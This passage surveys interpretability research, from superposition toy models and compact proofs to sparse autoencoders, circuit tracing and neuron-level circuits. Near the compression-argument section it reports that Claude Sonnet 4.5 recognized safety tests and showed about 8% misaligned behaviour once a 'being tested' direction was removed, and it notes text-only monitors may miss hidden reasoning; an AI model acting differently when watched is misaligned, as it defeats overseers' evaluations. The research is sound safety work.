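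Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions, making each feature 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important at right angles and dropped the other 15. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them. The less important features started sharing dimensions first, and eventually all of them did. A linear version of the network stored only five features, no matter how rare they were.

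Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. A more recent replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), included a control in which networks had as many dimensions as features. These networks did not use superposition at any of seven sparsity levels. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of features shared dimensions once each feature was absent 30% of the time. In this model, therefore, features share dimensions because there are too few for each feature to have its own.

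### The switch from dropping a feature to storing it

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the first feature has importance 1, the second has importance I (no greater than 1), and each is active with probability p. Leaving out the bias makes the losses easy to calculate.

If the network stores only the first feature, W = [1, 0], it misses the second one completely. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the loss is Ip/3.

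If it stores the two in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], it makes no error when only one is active. When both are active, the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and each is wrong by the smaller input. The square of the smaller input averages 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

Storing both is better when p < 2I/(1 + I). For a second feature one-tenth as important as the first, the threshold is about 0.18. As p falls below the threshold, the better solution jumps from giving the second feature no length to giving it full length. Elhage and colleagues call this a *phase change*, by analogy with water freezing. When they trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances, they found regions where the second feature was dropped, shared the dimension with the first, or replaced it.

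Some of the boundaries are sharper than others. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the bias-free case exactly in a comment published with the paper, and found that the best weights sometimes shift smoothly. He also found another solution, in which two common and important features point the same way and the network confuses them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the experimental diagrams show the solutions training reached, which may not be the best available. Larger claims about "phases" in real models would need evidence that training behaves similarly there, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats its own version of the diagram as a conceptual map rather than a theorem about every layer.

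### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored two of them, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

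In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. The table shows the outputs when only feature 1 is active, at full strength.

| Output | Before ReLU | After ReLU | After rescaling, with a bias of −0.447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Features 2 and 5 (neighbours) | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |
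| Features 3 and 4 | −0.809 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU removes the negative interference. A bias of −0.309 would remove the positive interference too, but it would also reduce the correct output from 1 to 0.691. Lengthening the directions makes up for this. If every overlap grows by a factor of 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, feature 1 comes out as 1 and the others as 0.

The correction distorts weaker inputs. At half strength, feature 1 comes out as 0.276 instead of 0.5, and it disappears if its input is below 0.309. The trained networks used only a slight negative bias, which leaves some interference but distorts weak features less.

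Two features active at once can cause a worse error. If features 1 and 3 are both active at full strength, the rescaled network outputs 0 for each of them and 0.447 for feature 2, which is absent. When each feature is active 5% of the time, only 2.3% of inputs have two or more active features, so such errors add little to the network's average loss. The share rises to 81% when each feature is active half the time.

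Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets by dividing its squared length by the total squared overlap along its direction:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a feature in the pentagon scores 2/5. This measure can mislead when features are packed very tightly. In the 2026 replication, a network had 160 very rare features in 20 dimensions, and each scored about 0.08. A cutoff of 0.1 would have classed all of them as dropped, even though the network reconstructed its inputs with low error.

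### What one neuron reveals

Suppose an observer of the pentagon network can see only the first of its two hidden units, and feature 1 points along that unit's axis. If the feature directions have unit length, the five features at full strength change the unit's activation by 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. An activation of 0.309 could therefore mean that feature 2 or feature 5 is fully active, or that feature 1 is weakly active. The second unit would distinguish these cases, because its activation would be 0.951 for feature 2, −0.951 for feature 5 and 0 for feature 1.

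This hidden layer has no ReLU, so nothing encourages features to line up with its units. Rotating all five directions together would change the units' values but not the network's outputs. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, as in the MLP layers of a transformer.

With ten features and five of these neurons, each neuron represented one feature as long as features were active at least half the time. When features were active between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important each had their own neuron and the next three shared two neurons. When features were active 4% of the time or less, the network represented all ten, each with a different pair of neurons. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, although typical runs often gave similar results.

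A further experiment showed that networks can also compute with features in superposition. The network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. Computing |x| exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features without sharing. When features were rare enough, the network computed approximate absolute values for more than 20.

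Many of the network's neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. An observer who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would wrongly conclude that it represented a single feature. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had already seen this pattern in language models, so a fair test of a neuron must include its weaker activations.

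### How far the toy model carries over

The experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition and why removing it might reduce performance. Elhage and colleagues could eliminate superposition from their toy networks by penalizing hidden activations, but the loss rose. With a fixed number of neurons, a network can represent fewer features if they don't share neurons. They suggested that a network with superposition might perform as well as a much larger one with a neuron for each feature. The advantage of superposition seems less clear when the amount of computation is fixed instead, because a model that runs only some of its neurons on each input can have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

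Elhage and colleagues also found that as superposition increased, networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes chosen to do the most harm. Training networks against such attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required unreasonably large attacks.

These experiments don't establish that large models use superposition, because the experimenters chose the number of features, their rarity and their importance, and in most experiments made them independent. Elhage and colleagues pointed to some supporting evidence, such as the greater number of polysemantic neurons in the later layers of an image classifier, where features are probably rarer. But other explanations could fit that pattern. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarizes research in which random starting weights or noise happened to align several features with one neuron early in training, and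 further training reinforced the overlap. A network can therefore have polysemantic neurons even when it has room to keep its features separate. Some researchers went further in 2026, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for ordinary networks.

The toy model nevertheless encouraged researchers to look for features as directions, which led to sparse autoencoders such as the one *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied to a one-layer transformer. It is also useful for testing new methods because the correct answer is known. For example, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used it to check a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms.

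Anthropic researchers have since studied a related problem in the weights. When features overlap, some connections between them may be useless by-products of the overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than on one example.

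### Training networks to have one feature per neuron

If features share neurons because there are too few neurons, a wider hidden layer should reduce the sharing. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, using a task that let them change the number of neurons without changing the size of the input. They mixed 512 features at random into 64 numbers and trained a network to recover the original features. On average, 8 features were active at a time. Most of their networks had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features. They then activated each feature separately and counted a neuron as having one meaning if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

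Changing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the weights, produced networks with the same loss but very different neurons. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one dedicated neuron each, and 5 had two. Jermyn and colleagues worked out how the monosemantic networks recovered the features but could not explain the most polysemantic ones, even though they knew every feature and had the same number of neurons to examine. This is good evidence, within a toy setting, that networks of the same size and performance can differ in how easy they are to understand.

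Jermyn and colleagues also found a way to steer training towards clean neurons, which each have one meaning. These neurons tended to have negative biases, which stop them responding to weak interference. The researchers therefore started the biases at about −1 and let them drift towards 0 during the first half of training. This gave mostly clean networks at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss.

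The method's effect on performance depended on network width. Networks with 16 to 128 neurons performed equally well with and without it, those with 256 to 512 did slightly worse with it, and those with more neurons than features did better. Wider networks had more clean neurons but took more computation. To reduce the computation, the researchers removed connections at random before training, but even modest removal raised the loss so much that a dense network did better for the same computation. This is evidence against random sparsity, but the experiment didn't test methods that choose during training which connections to keep.

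The clean networks still contained some polysemantic neurons, about as many as there were input dimensions (65 for 64 dimensions, 33 for 32 and 130 for 128). Together, these neurons added a small amount to each output, proportional to the strength of that output's feature. Their role could be understood only by looking at them as a group, so even in these networks, examining neurons one at a time would have missed it.

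The method also has limits. Clean neurons became scarce as the average number of active features approached the number of input dimensions, and almost none remained at twice that number. On a version of the task that required absolute values, the negative starting bias had to be combined with other changes to training, although the cleaner networks had lower loss. Jermyn and colleagues called their approach fragile and did not try it on a language model.

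### Proofs as a test of understanding

Even when a network's features are known, an explanation of how it uses them may still be incomplete. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a strict test of understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is with less work than trying every input.

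Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%. Each one copies whatever number it attends to, and it attends mostly to the largest because attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in a number's value.

A proof here is a calculation on the network's weights, together with a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Wherever the explanation of the network leaves something out, the calculation must use the worst case for accuracy.

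| Proof strategy | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking numbers three at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Avoid checking three at a time, with the cheapest bound on attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

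The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy takes about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input. It relies on a theorem that if a network with this architecture answers certain simpler inputs correctly, it also answers the rest correctly. Cutting the number of operations by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 70.2%.

The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% shows the value of knowing that one quantity in the calculation hardly depends on anything else, which allows a better estimate for almost no extra work. The crude method takes the worst case of each quantity separately, even when two quantities depend on the same input number and that number would need to have two values at once. More generally, for proofs of about the same length, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for networks whose weights matched the explanation more closely.

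The main obstacle was what the researchers call *structureless noise*. The matrix that determines attention is the product of several smaller matrices, and it is dominated by one pattern about 620 times stronger than the next. Each smaller matrix is also close to a simple pattern, with a small remainder in which the researchers found no structure. These remainders do little harm in practice, but a proof that uses only the simple patterns must assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way. The estimated error is then orders of magnitude too large, and the guarantee is worthless. Multiplying out the matrices avoids this but makes the proof longer.

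Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise does not build up. If so, part of the difficulty is that even the shortest accurate explanation is long, and clean neurons alone would not change that. An architecture that left less noise in the weights might help, but their experiments did not include one.

The proofs scaled to longer inputs. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, testing every possible input would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The method that guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy for four numbers guaranteed at least 88.4% for 20, in under two minutes. The networks were still tiny, so this shows only that the method can handle a very large number of possible inputs.

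### Explanations that failed the test

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier papers about how networks with one hidden layer learn to combine elements of a group, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Both earlier explanations were plausible, but Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed, even though the networks were small and their task has a full mathematical description. A proof based on their own explanation ran three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

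*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found a similar gap in networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after division. Its explanation was that the neurons together approximate an integral. The relative error of this approximation was between 0.03 and 0.05, but the upper bounds guaranteed by the fast proof were between 0.48 and 0.70. The explanation seems right about the main mechanism but incomplete about why the approximation is so accurate.

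Larger models also pose a practical problem, because researchers have so far written these proofs by hand (*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, 2026). Another option is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without guaranteeing the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for networks with random weights, where noise has known statistics. Trained networks remain an open problem, and the researchers think a solution will probably need information about how training changed the weights.

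Even very small networks can be hard to explain completely. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC argues that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very large ones. Since a model with a few hundred parameters is already far smaller than any language model, reducing the number of parameters will not be enough to make a model understandable.

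## Attempts to reverse-engineer trained language models

For several years, the leading interpretability teams hoped to reverse-engineer language models with billions of parameters, though ARC's researchers struggle to explain networks with a few hundred. The teams planned to break a model's activations into features and then trace how those features affect one another and the output. Their results are the most direct evidence about premise 2, the claim that complexity makes post-hoc explanations unfaithful, partial or impractical.

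### Training a sparse autoencoder

If a model stores its features in overlapping directions, someone has to find those directions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from data. Researchers run the finished model on a large body of text and record its activations at one point, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. The SAE then trains on these recordings as a separate module while the model stays frozen, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe. For each recorded activation x, which is a list of numbers, the SAE computes

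f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

The list f is much longer than x. Its entries are called *latents*, and researchers hope that each one matches a single feature. Every latent has its own direction, given by a column of W_d, so x′ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active. With those directions held at length 1, a basic SAE minimizes

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight. Other versions penalize the number of active latents or keep only the k strongest. Researchers interpret a latent much as they would a neuron, by reading the passages that activate it.

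### Errors, absorption and splitting

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reconstructs the activation x exactly, and whatever it misses is also missing from any explanation built on it. Raising the sparsity penalty λ gives fewer active latents but more error. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that the error was significant and showed "no signs of going away". The team also said it had no way to tell from a given error what an SAE could be trusted to do.

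The penalty on activity also distorts the latents. Suppose a model represents the word "short" as the sum of two directions at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself, each with strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each direction has a total activity of 2. If the latent for "short" instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activation alone, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the second solution. The "starts with S" latent then stays off for "short", although it activates for most other words beginning with S. Researchers call this *absorption*. It is a problem because the latent appears to have a simple meaning, and its exceptions are hard to notice among the examples that fit.

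In a larger dictionary (the full set of latents), one latent can *split* into several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, in a small dictionary and three in a larger one. More specific latents reduce the reconstruction error without increasing the number active at once, so training a larger dictionary favors splitting categories whether or not the model treats them as separate. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size before training, and no size is known to be correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists duplicated latents, latents that never activate, and latents that change when the SAE is retrained from a different random start.

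Summary scores can hide meaningless latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a deliberately bad sparse autoencoder (SAE) in which most latents each respond to a single pair of words, while a few carry everything else. With 100,000 latents and activations of 4,000 numbers, 96,000 latents could be perfectly readable and the other 4,000 meaningless. This SAE would score 96% for readability when averaged over latents, although nearly all the information passes through the 4,000 meaningless ones. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active.

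Some of these faults may be fixable. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, seem to have substantially reduced absorption. But Smith and colleagues doubt that all the faults will go away, and are unsure whether models contain a set of "true concepts" for an SAE to find.

### Tracing circuits through learned features

Knowing what a model represents does not explain how it computes each representation from earlier ones. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues looked for the latents that matter to a given behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They used a linear approximation to estimate the effect of ablating each latent, which is much faster than ablating them one by one.

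The circuits Marks and colleagues found were small, with about 100 nodes accounting for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and about 500 for Google's larger Gemma 2 2B. Circuits built from neurons instead of latents needed roughly 1,500 nodes for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma to account for only half. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because some nodes are "error nodes", each of which contains everything an SAE failed to reconstruct at one place in the model. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, the circuits largely stopped working. Other researchers have since gone back to tracing circuits on ordinary neurons.

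MLP layers cause a further difficulty. An SAE latent usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of one latent on another across an MLP layer changes with the input. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) avoids this by replacing the layer. A *transcoder* is a wider network with few active latents, trained to produce the MLP layer's output from its input. Between two transcoder latents, the direct connection through the residual stream is a simple product:

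contribution of i to j = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the activation of the earlier latent, dᵢ is the direction it writes to, and eⱼ is the direction the later latent reads from. Only zᵢ depends on the input, so the rest of the connection can be computed from the weights once for all inputs. In the paper, transcoders trained on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and readable as SAEs.

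In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each latent can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and every later one. To explain one prompt, they run the original model, record its attention patterns, and hold them fixed in the replacement. They also add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's error, so that the replacement's output exactly matches the original's. With attention fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and corrections. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows, leaving out those that hardly matter.

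A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, contains the best-known example. When an Anthropic model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California latents, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because the swap changed the original model's answer and not only the replacement model's.

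The companion paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. The researchers judged their own explanations, so the true share may be lower, and even a satisfying graph covers only part of the computation. Without the corrections, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*. The corrections make the totals match but have no interpretation. If they supply 40% of the input to an important latent, the graph leaves that share of the step unexplained.

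Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph also leaves out how the model computed them. It can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the attention layer attended to that word. For some questions, such as how a model picks the right option in a multiple-choice test, why the model attends where it does may be most of what there is to explain.

Each graph also covers only one prompt. The fixed part of the transcoder formula could be used to find connections that hold for every prompt, but many of those may be the interference weights Olah and colleagues described, which are by-products of overlapping features. An analyst who finds a mechanism on one prompt therefore can't assume that the model uses it on another.

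The method has spread despite these limits. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it available for popular open models, though it describes the graphs as only "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then replicated and extended the work on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features.

### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

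Without a list of a language model's true features, researchers can still test whether SAEs help with a task that matters for other reasons. Smith and colleagues did this in a study published in March 2025. The task was to tell from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with nine billion parameters, whether a user was asking for help with something harmful. Some harmful requests came with a *jailbreak*, which is text designed to stop a model from refusing. The harmless requests included some that looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful passage.

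The comparison method was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The SAE versions used one or a few latents instead. The researchers expected these to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

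The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 latents could, and they did well on familiar test data, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

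Another experiment showed that lost information was part of the problem. When a linear probe was trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its performance fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The SAE's error may remove information that a safety monitor needs in unusual cases, even if it has little effect in ordinary tests.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had helped to clean the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which distinguished the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. Removing such clues probably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues came to doubt their original reasoning, because harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case a probe could outperform even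 a perfect SAE. They also mention an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which SAEs had a slight advantage.

However, a wider comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached much the same result. Across many datasets, SAE probes did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, including when training data were scarce or labels were wrong. Adding SAEs to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement, and simpler methods could find the same faults in datasets. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers describe being "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against. This is a reason to be cautious about earlier successes that lacked such a comparison.

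DeepMind's team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority, though it still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. The results count against SAEs more than against post-hoc analysis in general. The linear probe is also a post-hoc method, and it performed the narrow task of detecting harmful intent almost perfectly, despite the complexity of a nine-billion-parameter model. However, a probe shows only that information about harmful intent is present and doesn't explain how the model uses it. Somebody also has to know the question in advance and label the examples.

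### The compression argument

Some critics think these disappointments were predictable. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) note that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. They argue that if this were possible, the model could probably have been far smaller in the first place.

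Critics of reverse-engineering also argue that a short explanation of a model tends to keep the general pattern and drop the exceptions. This matters because a model needs much of its complexity to handle exceptions, and safety failures often happen there. They also point to the field's record, including a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months analyzing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. The researchers found a group of components that seemed responsible, but those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

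The argument is convincing for complete explanations. A language model's file size is only an upper limit on K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes the same function, but even that program would be longer than a paragraph. If a model can output the capital of every country, for example, an exact description of the model must include those capitals.

People rarely ask for a complete explanation, though. An analyst can describe how a model looks up a country's capital without listing every capital. Rao similarly shows that an explanation of one region of inputs can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole function. The compression argument works only if useful questions about a model have answers nearly as long as the model, and Hendrycks and Hiscott give no general reason to believe that.

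Nanda and colleagues describe a case in which a very incomplete explanation of a model was enough to show that a safety test result was misleading. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to derive a single direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

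Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly cite this case as support for their view. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as a meteorologist studies pressure systems rather than molecules, and a single direction in activation space is such a pattern. They object mainly to building explanations up from the smallest parts, but the Dallas example is some evidence that this can work too, if only on a minority of prompts.

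Edge cases remain the harder problem for partial explanations. The hope in Wiblin's July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, is that catching 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be enough to help when combined with other methods. That depends on which concepts are missed. If the misses are random, at least some part of a dangerous plan that involves many concepts will probably be caught. If the misses are mostly rare and unusual concepts, as the SAE's losses on unfamiliar prompts suggest they might be, the average figure is little evidence of safety.

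The argument is also a problem for advocates of simpler architectures. Changing the architecture doesn't by itself lower K(f), so a capable model with sparse weights or named concepts would be just as impossible to describe in a paragraph as a dense one. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that only a complete explanation is useful, simpler design fails along with post-hoc analysis. If partial explanations are useful, the case for simpler design is that it makes them easier to find or more reliable, which experiments can test.

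### The field in late 2026 and the use of research agents

DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering and would judge its methods by whether they solved practical problems. It gave several reasons besides SAE error. Models now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so a single pass through the network is a small part of what needs explaining. Models also show *self-repair*, in which other parts compensate when a researcher ablates one, so an important part can look unimportant. The team saw some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but no sign that such models would become cheap enough to use at the frontier.

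Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. It had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to affect safety within about 18 months. Such work is increasingly needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

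Newer tools tend to be simpler than attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* identifies the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. It does this by averaging how small changes at that layer would affect later computation, over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate average to each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The improved lens is a single linear map per layer and identifies concepts more reliably, but it doesn't trace how one concept leads to another.

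Some researchers still defend the goal of complete understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers have been finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and cites work on models trained to have sparse connections as part of its evidence. That work made progress by changing the model rather than by better analyzing an ordinary one.

Labour may be the obstacle that has eased most. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, written by the head of Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on the subject full time. It argues that neural networks should still be easier to understand than living things, because researchers have full access to them and can run as many experiments as their computing power allows. It also argues that language models can take over the tedious work of sorting through a model's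 parts.

Language models already do much of the routine labelling. One model reads passages that activate a latent, along with some that don't, and writes a description. It then gets unlabelled passages and uses the description to estimate how strongly the latent responds to each. The description's score is the correlation between these estimates and the true activations. This makes it feasible to label a dictionary of 131,000 latents, which is too many for a team to label by hand.

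Some researchers also automate interpretability work with agents that plan and run experiments. Nanda and colleagues count it as progress that some investigations are now systematic enough for agents to carry out. Goodfire uses agents in its own research, but gives no figures for the work they save. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent helped choose which neurons to use for detecting harmful text and steering a model's behaviour.

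An investigation that once took months may therefore become practical. But reducing the labour doesn't restore information that an SAE has discarded or explain an attention pattern that the method holds fixed. It could also increase the number of plausible but unchecked descriptions, and Barez and colleagues list false confidence from incorrect or partial understanding among the field's main risks.

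Agents may offer a way around the limit on human memory. An agent could keep track of a circuit with 50,000 parts and answer questions about it, so no person would need to remember the whole explanation. But the person would be relying on one opaque model's explanation of another. A sensible safeguard would be to have the agent predict the result of an intervention before anyone runs it. For example, it could predict which answer the model will give when Texas is replaced with California.

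## Re-examinations of single neurons in standard networks

Researchers can apply agents and automatic labelling to ordinary neurons as easily as to SAE latents. For years few did, because most of the field considered single neurons too polysemantic to be worth interpreting. Premise 1 of the argument for simpler architectures relies partly on the same view, that the parts of an ordinary network don't match human concepts. In 2026, several teams re-examined single neurons and found them much easier to interpret than the field had assumed.

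### The neurons behind one grammatical choice

Neurons' poor reputation came partly from comparisons like the one by Marks and colleagues, in which circuits for subject-verb agreement needed far more neurons than SAE latents. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to the same benchmark with the open model Llama 3.1 8B. After they changed the method in two ways, the circuits no longer needed more neurons than SAE latents.

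One change was which activations counted as neurons. An MLP layer computes the activations of its hidden neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix to get a shorter vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of this shorter vector as neurons. There is no particular reason for features to align with single entries, because the vector could be rotated and the surrounding weights adjusted without changing what the model does. But the nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which encourages features to align with those neurons. Switching to the hidden neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, which probably explains much of the gap that Marks and colleagues found.

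The other change was to the way of estimating which neurons matter. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, takes a neuron's activation on one sentence opening ("The parents") and on a counterpart ("The parent"), moves between the two in small steps, and averages the sensitivity of the output along the way. It is noisy in deep models, and here it took ten backward passes through the network. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which takes one. RelP holds part of each nonlinear operation constant, so that the rest is linear and the contributions add up. For example, Llama's activation function is

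x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

At x = 2, this gives 2 × 0.881 = 1.76. The function's slope there is 1.09, so multiplying the slope by the input would credit the input with 2.18, more than the whole output. RelP treats 0.881 as a constant, so it credits the input with 1.76, the same as the output. It also holds attention patterns constant, as Anthropic's attribution graphs do.

RelP served only to choose the neurons. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues ran the original model, set every MLP neuron outside the circuit to its average, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb form. They scored the result as

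faithfulness = (circuit − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

If the full model preferred the right form by 5 points, the model with every neuron ablated by 1, and the circuit by 4.8, faithfulness would be (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness on sentences not used to choose them. Ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. The circuit also has no "error nodes", because neurons are part of the model rather than an approximation of it.

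Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which a model names the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and altering these neurons changed the model's answer. Anthropic's finding that a model computes the state first therefore doesn't depend on training a transcoder.

The circuits leave out the attention layers, which kept running in full because the ablations covered only MLP neurons. Choosing "are" over "is" in a template sentence is also among the simplest language tasks. Even a small circuit can consist of neurons that nobody can interpret.

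### What the cat-and-car neuron detects

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can make sense of most neurons. He co-authored *Zoom In*, which introduced many researchers to polysemantic neurons and superposition, and he now thinks that he and his colleagues misread their main examples.

Both examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One is neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other is a circuit in which a car feature seems to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if stored there for use in a later layer.

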